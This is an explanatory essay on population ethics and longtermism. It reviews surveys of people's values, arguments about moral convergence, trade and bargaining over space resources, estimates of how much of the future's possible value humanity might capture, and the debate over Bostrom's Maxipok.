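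Participants also cared about the average. Given a choice between 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale and a billion people halfway up it, they leaned towards the thousand, although the billion would have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. Those told to think hard leaned less strongly that way than those told to follow their gut. Many people may never think about totals. In one experiment, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness.

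The answers about suffering varied greatly with the question:

- Participants thought that adding a very happy person to a world was about as good as adding a very unhappy one was bad.
- To make a whole population better than nothing, they required about 62 per cent of its members to be happy when happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, and about 75 per cent when the comparison was between falling in love and being tortured.
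- In another study, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites, people on average wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

So the amount of happiness people require to make up for a given amount of suffering ranges from about one to about a hundred times as much. Some of the variation reflects differences between the cases, since torture probably feels worse than love feels good, but a hundredfold range makes any single figure unreliable. Some participants also worried about crowding despite the instructions, and the researchers hadn't specified that there were no other human populations elsewhere. Reinstein, summarising two reviews that the Unjournal commissioned, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

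Other surveys suggest that people care about humanity's future for reasons unrelated to the number of happy lives. In *The long-term future*, a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, more respondents hoped humanity would spread to other solar systems than preferred a population of ten billion to one billion. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a longer human history with fewer people alive at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. People who want humanity to explore and endure might settle many galaxies, but with small populations that could leave most of those galaxies' energy unused.

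Many people give the distant future lower priority than the present. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports that, in two samples Rethink Priorities analysed, 47 to 61 per cent of respondents prioritised people alive now, while 18 to 34 per cent preferred to treat future people equally.

### What people do with great wealth

Anyone who controls star systems will be vastly richer than anyone alive today, and wealth may change which desires people act on. Forethought considers a hopeful argument that greater wealth would make people more altruistic. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, but saving a second stranger is about as good as saving the first. On this argument, people would spend a growing share of their wealth on others as they got richer.

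For example, suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln x + y/10^9,

where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y the number they spend on others. An extra dollar for themselves adds 1/x, while an extra dollar for others always adds one billionth. They therefore keep everything up to a billion dollars and give away the rest. With a billion dollars they look completely selfish, but with a trillion they give away 99.9 per cent.

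The argument is sound, but it shows only that the wants that diminish most slowly will dominate people's spending as they get richer, and those wants need not be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who would value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Others might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Suppose the person in the example also likes shrines, and neither that want nor the desire to help others ever diminishes. If each dollar spent on shrines adds 1 per cent more satisfaction than a dollar spent on others, the person will spend everything beyond the first billion or so on shrines and nothing on other people.

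Hornsey's results are somewhat reassuring. If most people would be content with 120 years of youth and an IQ of 130, giving them what they want for their own lives would take almost none of the universe's resources. But the survey had no questions about shrines or rivalry, and the people who end up controlling galaxies may be unusually ambitious.

How today's billionaires spend their money is weak evidence of what people want. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. If they earn a real return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion, or about 6 per cent of that. Wealth also seems to correlate very little with the share people give, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative.

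But the 6 per cent figure depends on the denominator. Billionaires reinvest most of their returns, and Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Some may be saving to give more later, in which case 6 per cent understates their altruism. However, not all philanthropy is an attempt to do as much good as possible, and better technology will offer the rich new ways to spend money on themselves. The data therefore don't support a confident prediction in either direction.

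Greater wealth also hasn't led people to have the larger families that a linear view recommends. Birth rates fell as Americans grew richer, and most parents evidently preferred to spend their money on other things. Forethought calculates that if the total fertility rate in the United States had never dropped below four children per woman, over a billion people would live there now. A total utilitarian could regard the smaller population as an enormous loss, though Forethought grants that this is disputable.

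### Whether values are moving in one direction

What people want now would matter less if people everywhere were coming to want better things. The World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries, provides some evidence of a common trend. According to Forethought's summary, industrialisation and the later move to a knowledge economy tend to shift people from traditional to secular values and from a focus on survival to one on self-expression. Even most dictatorships now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

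Forethought also cites *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found a growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world over the past 40 years. The gap is widest on questions of personal choice, such as whether divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable. Acceptance of these rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. Forethought had not checked the paper closely, and warns that any measure of divergence depends on which values researchers include and how they weight them.

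The two findings could both be true if other countries are following the West with a delay. But many Asian countries became much richer over those 40 years, so a delay doesn't easily explain why acceptance there didn't rise. Even a clear worldwide trend might not last. If liberal values spread because they help industrial economies grow, they could lose that advantage once machines do the work.

Neither finding is much evidence for or against John's hypothesis. People in a country can become far more tolerant of divorce without caring more about insects or wanting to create unfamiliar kinds of joy.

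### Predicting choices that nobody has faced

John imagines people deciding whether a star's energy should support 10^20 human minds, a single godlike mind or 10^40 flashes of pleasure. Hardly anyone has had a reason to form a preference about this. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]* proposes large international surveys about the futures people want, because most existing samples are small and unrepresentative. But it says the distant future may be too unfamiliar for the answers to be informative.

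Researchers could describe such states to people in detail, and John's definition of humanly valued states allows for this. But the way a state is described strongly affects people's answers, as Weijers's versions of the experience machine show. Because people are attached to the status quo, what they want can also change when their circumstances do. People who grow up among digital minds may find it natural to create more of them, regardless of what earlier generations would have said in surveys.

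Surveys are also poor at detecting rare wants. If one person in a million cares most about the best use of resources, a survey of 1,000 people will almost certainly miss them. But if resources are divided in proportion to what people want, and nothing people create has negative value, that group alone would secure about a millionth of the possible value. For the share to be as low as 10^-20, the desire for the best use, added up over everyone alive, would have to be about a ten-billionth of one person's total desire. Some people already say they want hedonium, so on a hedonist view John's most extreme figure is plausible only if they want the wrong kind of hedonium or get far less than their share of resources.

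## Whether reflection would lead people to the most valuable states

A state that few people want today could still fill much of the future if people come to want it. Forethought uses the analogy of aircraft, which are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange metal but are common because engineers set out to build them, like the cars in Moorhouse's example. It adds that very few possible genomes code for working wings, but wings evolved more than once. A rare state can therefore become common if enough people aim for it accurately, or if some other process favours it.

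*Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of unsigned working notes, argues that ordinary evidence can make us confident of something that was very improbable beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10^68, but looking through the pack is enough to make us confident of the order. This example is a reply to the argument that we would need extraordinary evidence to expect an excellent arrangement of matter, simply because such arrangements are a tiny fraction of all arrangements.

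A weakness of the aircraft analogy is that everyone can see when an aircraft stays on the ground or crashes, but a society that misses nearly all the value it could have had may notice nothing wrong. The analogy is therefore reassuring only if something would lead people to correct their moral mistakes as reliably as crashes lead engineers to correct design mistakes.

According to Forethought, convergence would require most people with power to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and to be motivated to act on it. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them must also be willing to do something else if she learns that it would be better. If such convergence were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because he too would discover what was best and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts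 of Forethought's essay believed this.

### If moral realism is true

John considers an argument that his hypothesis is false whether or not moral realism is true. By moral realism, he means that some moral answers are correct for everyone, so ideal reasoners can't disagree unless one of them is mistaken. If realism is true, the argument goes, people will eventually find the best states and want them. If it is false, value depends on what people care about, and hardly anyone cares about hedonium, so it isn't especially valuable. John replies that both inferences are too hasty, and he considers three kinds of realism in turn.

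According to non-naturalist realism, moral facts are irreducibly "over and above" the facts about the natural world, as Carlsmith puts it in *The despair of normative realism bot*. John says that such facts have no causal power, so they can't lead anyone to the correct moral view, and people who hold it are just lucky.

John's reply may prove too much, because numbers arguably have no causal power either, yet mathematicians from different cultures agree about arithmetic. The working notes suggest that moral truth might attract rational beings as strongly as mathematical truth does. But moral philosophers have no method as decisive as checking a proof, so the comparison shows only that convergence is possible. If only luck connects people's beliefs to the moral facts, John also has little reason to trust his own judgement about which states are extremely valuable.

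Naturalist realism treats moral properties as part of nature, like mass or charge. Some naturalists think people detect these properties through empathy or introspection. John accepts that this would produce some convergence, but only among descendants who still have these capacities. People who redesign their minds might lose them.

On another naturalist view, loosely attributed in the notes to the philosopher Peter Railton, moral truth is whatever set of practices people non-randomly converge on, so convergence is accurate by definition. The objection in the notes is that if we can influence what people converge on, we can make a practice right just by promoting it.

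Kantian constructivists hold that anyone who reasons in a certain way is committed to particular moral conclusions. John asks which minds reason in that way, and doubts that an AI trained to predict the next word necessarily has the right concepts. In a discussion of his essay, he extended this doubt to humans. He said that the Kantian hope requires people to value reasoning, to share roughly the same way of reasoning, and to find that it gives clear answers. He rejected all three assumptions but didn't explain why.

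Even if everyone reached the correct moral view, they might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. Forethought suggests that if they do, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If they don't, people can believe they ought to give and still keep their money.

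Forethought expects this gap to be large because the correct moral view would probably seem weird, even alien, to most people. That is plausible if the correct view recommends hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), but moral realism doesn't imply that the correct view would seem weird. A realist can believe that love and knowledge are the greatest goods, and most people already want both.

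### If moral realism is false

Anti-realists usually think that value depends on what people care about. Some might conclude that nothing can be more valuable than people take it to be, and that John's hypothesis is therefore false by definition. John replies that people disagree about what is valuable. Hedonium may matter enormously by one person's values even if it matters little by most people's, and that person has reason to regret how little others want it.

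People can also be mistaken about their own values. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives hypothetical examples. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Cindy tries to raise average happiness, but would try to raise total happiness instead if she knew more about what her current goal implies.

John takes another objection more seriously. Human values developed on Earth, so they may not settle anything about states as unfamiliar as hedonium. Someone might have no preference between hedonium and "shmedonium", John's name for a close variant, even after learning every relevant fact and hearing every argument.

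John doubts this is true of him, because thinking about insects changed his mind. He now believes that all insect life together is intrinsically more valuable than the human species. But he finds it hard to say whether he discovered what really mattered to him or was deceiving himself.

His experience shows that arguments can give a person definite views about unfamiliar things, but not that his earlier values determined those views. If they did, he would have reached the same conclusion after hearing the arguments in a different order or from different people. Carlsmith suspects that order often matters. In one of his examples, a person meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, and ends up living in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

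As with the incomparable futures discussed earlier, the objection defeats John's hypothesis only if people's values leave open both how the strange states compare with familiar ones and how they compare with each other. Having no preference among hedonium's variants only widens the range of states that would satisfy those values.

### Which reflection counts

Many anti-realists say that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view but doubts that it always gives one answer.

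Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who has all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to an ordinary human. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien.

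To answer the question, he would need to know which kinds of reflection to trust. More information wouldn't settle how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. His present preferences about how to reflect may conflict. He could ask which method his ideal self would endorse, but a process that brainwashed him into maximising paper clips could also make him endorse the brainwashing.

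Carlsmith still expects his possible ideal selves to agree on some things. For instance, few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Such agreement could prevent many terrible futures. But if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than merely good ones, people can agree about everything they want to avoid and still lose almost all the value.

Forethought makes a similar argument about different people. Even two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best, and such a disagreement can lead to a great loss of value, as in the earlier example of two hedonists. If realism is false, nothing outside the two people determines who is right.

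Pleasure may not be a single kind of thing. Forethought quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who saw no distinctive quality common to quenching a thirst, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. People also value some experiences that would repel them in other contexts, such as exhaustion during exercise and sadness during a film. This is a problem for the view that the best experiences are those that attract us most strongly, which would give everyone the same target.

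Philosophers who define value by ideal reflection disagree about whether people would converge. According to the working notes, Michael Smith has some confidence that fully rational people's desires would converge, David Lewis leaves the question open, and David Sobel thinks convergence is unlikely. Some commenters on Forethought's essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want, which would make disagreement less harmful. Forethought replies that the commenters and those other people may all have changed beyond recognition by then, so their expectation could be like a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

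### Walking away from a shared start

People with very different outlooks already agree about a good deal, but Forethought thinks this is weak evidence of where long reflection would lead them. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they can be far apart after a hundred miles.

Forethought also describes a mathematical version, in which each person's views move at random across a plane, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. If they reflect 10,000 times as long, their views end up about 100 times as far apart.

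The result depends on assuming that the steps are independent. People who reflect together hear many of the same arguments, and may respond to them in similar ways. If the correlation between their steps is 0.99, the expected distance between them at any given time is a tenth of what it would be for independent walkers. It still grows without limit, and after 100 times as much reflection it reaches the distance expected for independent walkers at the earlier time. If something pulls both people towards the same point, and pulls harder the further away they are, the expected distance stops growing. The model therefore shows what happens if reflection has no common destination, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

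Some present agreement also comes from social pressure rather than reflection. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that no longer needed one another's trade or approval might express, and eventually develop, much more varied values.

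### Moral catastrophes that people failed to notice

History gives some evidence that sincere people are often wrong about morality. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid class divisions. These arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and even their victims often didn't recognize them as wrong.

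Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our own society probably has serious moral blind spots, because nearly every other society has had them. He points out that the Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

Williams adds an argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose that on each of 15 independent issues, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, we are 95 per cent confident that our society isn't doing something catastrophically wrong. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. Williams thinks the true figure is lower, because there are more than 15 such issues and because we can err in opposite directions on many of them, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently.

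The same history can support optimism. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress (2020)*, a blog post, contrasts Williams with the philosopher Michael Huemer, who sees the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as progress towards objectively correct values. If Huemer is right, people correct very large errors, although it can take thousands of years.

But we judge this progress by the values it produced. Forethought borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and could feel lucky to be standing in the right place. Similarly, people in any period tend to find that history has been moving towards their own values. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people might call that progress.

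Williams addresses his argument to fellow realists, and anti-realists can reject much of it. For realists, the argument is good evidence that careful, well-meaning people can overlook something enormous, but weaker evidence about what they would overlook after far more reflection than anyone has yet done.

### Reasons to expect convergence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that competition favours patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children or work harder to shape lasting institutions. Short-term self-interest should therefore lose influence over time, and the future will depend mostly on what people want for the long term.

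Christiano thinks these long-term wants are fairly similar. Most people don't want to lock in hasty values and would rather act on what they would want if they were wiser. Even people who favour their own nation or family want something close to what he wants, because wanting a certain group of people to flourish isn't very different from wanting people to flourish. He guesses that if people bargain successfully, humanity's mixture of long-term values would achieve perhaps a tenth as much value as his own values would, judged by his own values, but probably not as little as a thousandth. A tenth of the possible value would fall well short of a mostly-great future, but it would be 10^19 times John's most extreme figure.

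The estimate rests on Christiano's impressions, mostly of academics and intellectuals. It also reflects that he gives less weight to those of his values that depend on accidents of his upbringing, and that he wants to support the values of people who would support his. Someone without these attitudes might think the same future loses much more value. Forethought notes that people can be extremely patient in pursuit of their own interests or a misguided ideology, so patience doesn't guarantee good aims either.

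Better information should remove some moral disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought thinks AI will probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. If most moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, these advances could bring people's moral views much closer together.

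People may not want open-ended advice, however. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether their values are wrong. Forethought also imagines someone who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but who might still buy their partner a birthday present. Even someone willing to listen might not understand the arguments that would persuade their wiser self. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

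Another reason for hope is that people might learn how good an experience is by having it. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without believing that you are. If goodness is likewise a property of experiences that we are directly aware of, anyone who has an extremely good experience will tend to recognise how good it is. People with very different starting points could then learn the same thing, and realists could check their beliefs about value against experience, much as engineers check their designs with test flights.

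But it is hard to tell whether someone has learned the value of an experience or merely been changed by it. Carlsmith describes people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines and come to regard that bliss as the highest good. They may have learned how good it is or become addicted, and they would say the same thing in either case.

People also have to try the best experiences to learn from them. In an example from the working notes, an unusual state of matter supports experiences a hundred times better than any other, and a civilisation that never explored it could miss 99 per cent of the possible value. Humans may be unable to have some experiences, just as Forethought says that a bat can't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People would then have to rely on the reports of very different minds.

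Forethought concludes that human nature alone is unlikely to lead people to the same very narrow target. If convergence happens, it will probably be because strong arguments or the nature of experience lead many kinds of minds, including aliens and AIs, to the truth. This conclusion depends on the target being both narrow and far from ordinary human values. On what *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls a "humanity forever" view, great futures are recognisably human in their values. People would then start close to the target, and their shared psychology might be enough for them to converge on it.

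### Choices made before reflection is complete

Even if people would eventually converge, they may make irreversible choices first. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if AI causes explosive industrial growth, people could begin to settle other star systems within years or decades. During the first periods of settlement, people would claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever have. If resources went to whoever claimed them first, a few people might control most of them before anyone had reflected much on how to use them.

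People have so far done little of the moral thinking needed for such choices. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that nobody, himself included, has a picture of what a good society would look like in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings.

The forces that Christiano relies on are also slow. He describes selection favouring patience over periods such as a thousand years. In the comments on his essay, a reader questioned whether altruistic values would survive the transition to machine intelligence. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem, but put the chance below 90 per cent.

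Even without settling anywhere, people could lose the ability to correct their mistakes. Forethought mentions ideas that almost anyone who considers them adopts, and that then make people less willing to change their minds again. Competition might also shape the future so strongly that nobody really chooses it, even if everyone agrees about what would be best.

Williams recommends that societies treat moral inquiry as urgent, save resources and stay flexible, so that they can change course quickly when they discover a mistake. For space settlement, this would mean postponing permanent claims until people had thought much longer about how to use what they claim. This works only if nearly everyone able to settle space agrees to wait, since a single group could claim a great deal while the others reflected.

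An early agreement might be easier to reach because, as Forethought points out, nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection. People might therefore agree now to a shared procedure for reflecting and deciding, but refuse it later, once they know whether it would favour their own values.

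## What human-led futures would capture through division and trade

People can disagree permanently about what is best and still each get most of what they value. John takes this idea from a short story in the afterword to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In his retelling, humanity has developed superintelligent AI and plans to settle the universe. It first divides the reachable stars equally among all living people and lets them trade. Environmentalists acquire the star systems with habitable planets, a small part of the whole, to preserve biological life. The story's equivalent of classical utilitarians don't mind waiting, so they take many very distant stars and eventually turn them into hedonium. Each group gets most of the possible value by its own standards without persuading the other.

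### Trading for different things

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one star in a thousand has a habitable planet and environmentalists are 1 per cent of the population. An equal division gives them 1 per cent of the habitable systems and 1 per cent of the other stars, which they don't need. They could then offer about ten ordinary stars for each habitable one they lack. If everyone else accepts, environmentalists go from having 1 per cent of what they value to having all of it, and everyone else ends up with more stars than before.

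The utilitarians need much better terms, because they want most of the universe. Suppose they are also 1 per cent of the population and one star in a thousand is nearby. To end up with half of all stars, they would have to get about 49,000 distant stars for each nearby one they traded away. People who count each year as 1 per cent less important than the one before would accept that rate if the distant stars became useful 1,100 years later than the nearby ones. Other large galaxies are millions of light years away, so the delay for their stars would be far longer. But if the other owners are as patient as the utilitarians, they have no reason to trade at that rate.

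Forethought describes a similar deal, in which people with common-sense values settle the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy. Differences other than patience can also make such deals possible. People may differ in which kinds of star system they care about, how much they prefer places close to home, or how willing they are to claim a galaxy that aliens might already have settled. People with superintelligent advisers would less often disagree about what an asset will be worth, which could weaken one motive for trade. But AI could also make contracts impossible to break and search for deals that nobody would otherwise notice.

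### Sharing the same resources

Two groups that want the same stars can still trade if one use of them satisfies both. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, which might satisfy hedonists as well as people who mainly value wisdom.

We can calculate how much a minority could gain from such a compromise. Let s be the minority's share of all resources. For each unit of resources that goes to the shared use, let c be the fraction of value the majority loses compared with its favourite use, and let b be the fraction of the best possible value that the minority gets. If everyone's view is linear, the majority does at least as well as it would without a deal if the shared use takes up at most s/c of all resources. The minority can therefore capture at most b × s/c from the shared use, or b if s/c is greater than 1. In the table, the minority owns 1 per cent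 of resources and b is 90 per cent.

| Value the majority loses on each shared unit | Most the minority can capture |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% or more | 1% (no gain from a deal) |

A real bargain would probably give the majority some of the gain, so these figures are upper limits. They still show that a small group could get a great deal if others had to give up little for its aims. Forethought argues, for example, that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, the few who do could pay for large improvements, provided those improvements were cheap.

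In *tylermjohn's Quick takes*, John expects to gain little even from ideal trade, because he most wants stars, which others want too. But he thinks he might be able to pay the owners of digital slaves to make the slaves extremely happy.

The value of this deal to a hedonist depends on how much more pleasure hedonium produces than happy workers do from the same resources. If it produces 10,000 times as much, making every worker in the universe happy achieves at most a ten-thousandth of the possible value. Hedonists with 1 per cent of the stars could produce a hundred times as much pleasure as all those workers by making hedonium themselves. So the more the best use of resources exceeds all the others, the less a compromise is worth to people who want that best use.

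Trade therefore does least for people with linear views who want different, highly specific things from the same resources. Forethought adds that similar values can make trade even less useful. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The hedonists described earlier who want different kinds of hedonium are in the same position, so each group would end up with little more than its initial share.

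That makes the initial share crucial if the correct view is linear. Few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic, which suggests that altruists could start with a good share of the resources this group controls. But after long reflection, or once they are extremely rich, many more people might want as many galaxies as possible, including for selfish reasons. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N is altruistic at the time of bargaining, altruists will make up about 10/N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of that group.

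### John's lower bound

John proposes a lower bound on the value of the future, the probability of ideal trade multiplied by the share of resources that people with the right values control. Trade is voluntary, so these people can refuse any deal that leaves them with less than they could achieve alone. If they control a share r of resources and the correct view is linear, the future captures at least a share r of the possible value. If ideal trade has probability p, and we count every other future as worth nothing, the expected share of value is at least p × r, where r is now their average share of resources in the futures with ideal trade.

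In answer to questions from MacAskill, tylermjohn suggested numbers for both quantities. He put the chance of a suitably ideal kind of trade at about one in 20. For the share of resources, he supposed that one in 20 members of the elite become hedonists of a certain kind, with a one in 30 chance that such hedonists all come to want much the same thing. He multiplied these to get one in 600. Multiplying that by the chance of trade gives a lower bound of one in 12,000, or about 0.008 per cent.

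John says he made these numbers up. The 1/600 is also an average over possibilities, not a share he expects in any particular future. If the hedonists do agree, they control 5 per cent of resources.

Even one person's equal share, about 10^-10 of all resources, would be far above John's most extreme figure of 10^-20. But the derivation assumes that none of the other owners do net harm, so this share isn't a lower bound if some of them might.

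### What could prevent good trades

Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone with the correct moral view takes part in the bargaining. If one person in a thousand has that view and ten people chosen at random control everything, the chance that at least one of them has it is only 1 per cent. With ten thousand people in control, somebody almost certainly does. The expected share of resources held by people with the correct view is a thousandth in both cases, but in the first there is usually nobody to make the trades that could increase it. People who seize power also aren't a random sample, and may be less likely than others to want what is best.

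Political rules can also block trade. A majority could ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority values enormously. John therefore favours collective decision methods that, unlike a simple vote, account for how strongly people want things. He would like somebody to build a "bargain solver", a tool that AI systems could use to find the agreement that gives a group's members as much as possible of what they want.

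Some people may refuse to sell their stars because they care what the buyers would do with them. A reader of John's essay imagined someone who thinks simulated human lives are the best form of life but no better than an empty universe. This person would always prefer simulated humans to hedonium. The reader suspected that many religions, especially those that claim to apply to everyone, would lead their followers to similar attitudes.

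The timing of a bargain also matters. Today, people could get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of, such as comfort and good health. Forethought warns that once people have all of these, they may want ever more resources, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

The most serious danger is threats. One side might commit to making the world worse by the other side's standards unless it gets concessions. Whether or not the victims give in, they will probably think the world is worse than if the side threatening them had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

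A few threats, if carried out, could outweigh everything else. If 1 per cent of resources went to uses ten times as bad as the best use is good, the loss would be a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. A future that otherwise captured 5 per cent of that value would then be worse than extinction. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely, and doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. It still recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. It thinks that without threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. It also recommends giving a small fraction of resources to people whose moral views are easy to satisfy, since this could achieve nearly everything they value while taking little from others.

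### Good results that nobody aims at

Trade can lead to the best uses of resources only if somebody wants those uses. Forethought also considers whether the future could go well if nobody did. People have made the world much richer while mostly trying to enrich themselves, so perhaps they could make it much better while pursuing their own good. Knowledge and great feats of engineering may also be valuable in themselves, and people will want them as means to other ends.

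Forethought expects such a future to fall well short of the best. People who value knowledge only for its uses will produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake, just as someone who wants to be well read buys fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Self-interested people also have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and on a linear view those lives could account for most of the possible value.

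### Published estimates of the share captured

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, assuming that humanity survives. Forethought reports that some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and that further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and very different expectations can produce the same average. Someone could arrive at 7 per cent by thinking that 7 per cent of futures will be as good as possible and the rest worthless, or by thinking that every future will capture exactly 7 per cent of the possible value.

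John is far more pessimistic about convergence. His off-the-cuff estimate of the chance that people in general will converge on what is right is about 2.4 × 10^-6. Nearly all of it comes from multiplying four guesses:

- a chance of one in 10,000 that some moral or religious truth exists of a kind he says he doesn't understand;
- a 20 per cent chance that people start from a position that leads them to it;
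- a 30 per cent chance that they get there before other values become permanent;
- a 40 per cent chance that it strongly motivates them.

The result depends mostly on the first guess. Someone who thought such a truth had a 50 per cent chance of existing and accepted John's other guesses would put the chance of convergence at 1.2 per cent, which is 5,000 times John's estimate.

John's more generous figure of 1/600 is still 30 to 60 times smaller than MacAskill's range, partly because John thinks that at most a handful of people, if any, share his exact values. He also expects our superintelligent descendants to follow their own enlightened self-interest, and thinks MacAskill may disagree. Christiano's guess of about a tenth is close to MacAskill's range.

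### Improving the future or preventing extinction

A low expected share affects what people who care about the distant future should work on. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* distinguishes work on survival, which reduces the risk that humanity's future will permanently have almost no value, from work on flourishing, which makes the future better if humanity survives. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of futures where humanity survives.

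Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and surviving futures have an average value of 0.1, where the best feasible future has a value of 1. The expected value is then 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72. This supports Forethought's conclusion that the failure to flourish is the larger problem. However, the comparison leaves out how hard it is to make progress on each problem, which could easily reverse the priority.

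Bostrom has proposed the opposite emphasis in a rule of thumb called Maxipok: people who want to do impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, summarise the case against this rule that they make in *Beyond Existential Risk*. That paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

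benefit = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid catastrophe. P′ and K′ are the values of P and K if somebody takes the action. The first term is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from improving futures without catastrophe.

Their example is whether to form a strong world government. The government would remove a 1 per cent risk that terrorists cause human extinction with biological weapons, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If K is 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government does more harm than good. Under Maxipok, it should still be formed. The example proves that following Maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, but not how often it does. If the government made the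 future only half a per cent less valuable, forming it would be the right choice.

The rule would be reliable if every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless and nobody could bring about one in between. MacAskill and Assadi argue against this assumption, even when the best use of resources is vastly better than all others. Different groups will probably control different parts of space. If those who pursue the best use control 30 per cent of space and the others do nothing very good or bad, the future captures about 30 per cent of the possible value. Giving people with better values slightly more influence when settlement begins would then make the future slightly better.

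One reader objected that dividing space among very many groups would make surviving futures more alike. If a million independent groups each have a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best use, almost every surviving future will capture very close to 1 per cent of the possible value. This is a good reason to expect surviving futures to cluster around one level of value, but people might still be able to change that level. If better arguments or institutions raised each group's chance to 2 per cent, the future would be twice as good.

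Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, raises a different objection. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which forced them to argue against an unusually strong assumption about how futures cluster. A rule of thumb can be useful without always being right, and he would want practical guidance on finding something better before giving it up. He is also sympathetic to a weaker assumption, that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could otherwise have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. If it holds, Maxipok would be right more often, but nobody knows how bad typical permanent changes are.

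There are also practical reasons to focus on preventing extinction. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), OscarD suggested that preventing extinction will be easier because more people will support it, while fewer will work on improving values. Rival governments might agree not to destroy the world long before they agree on what kind of future to pursue.

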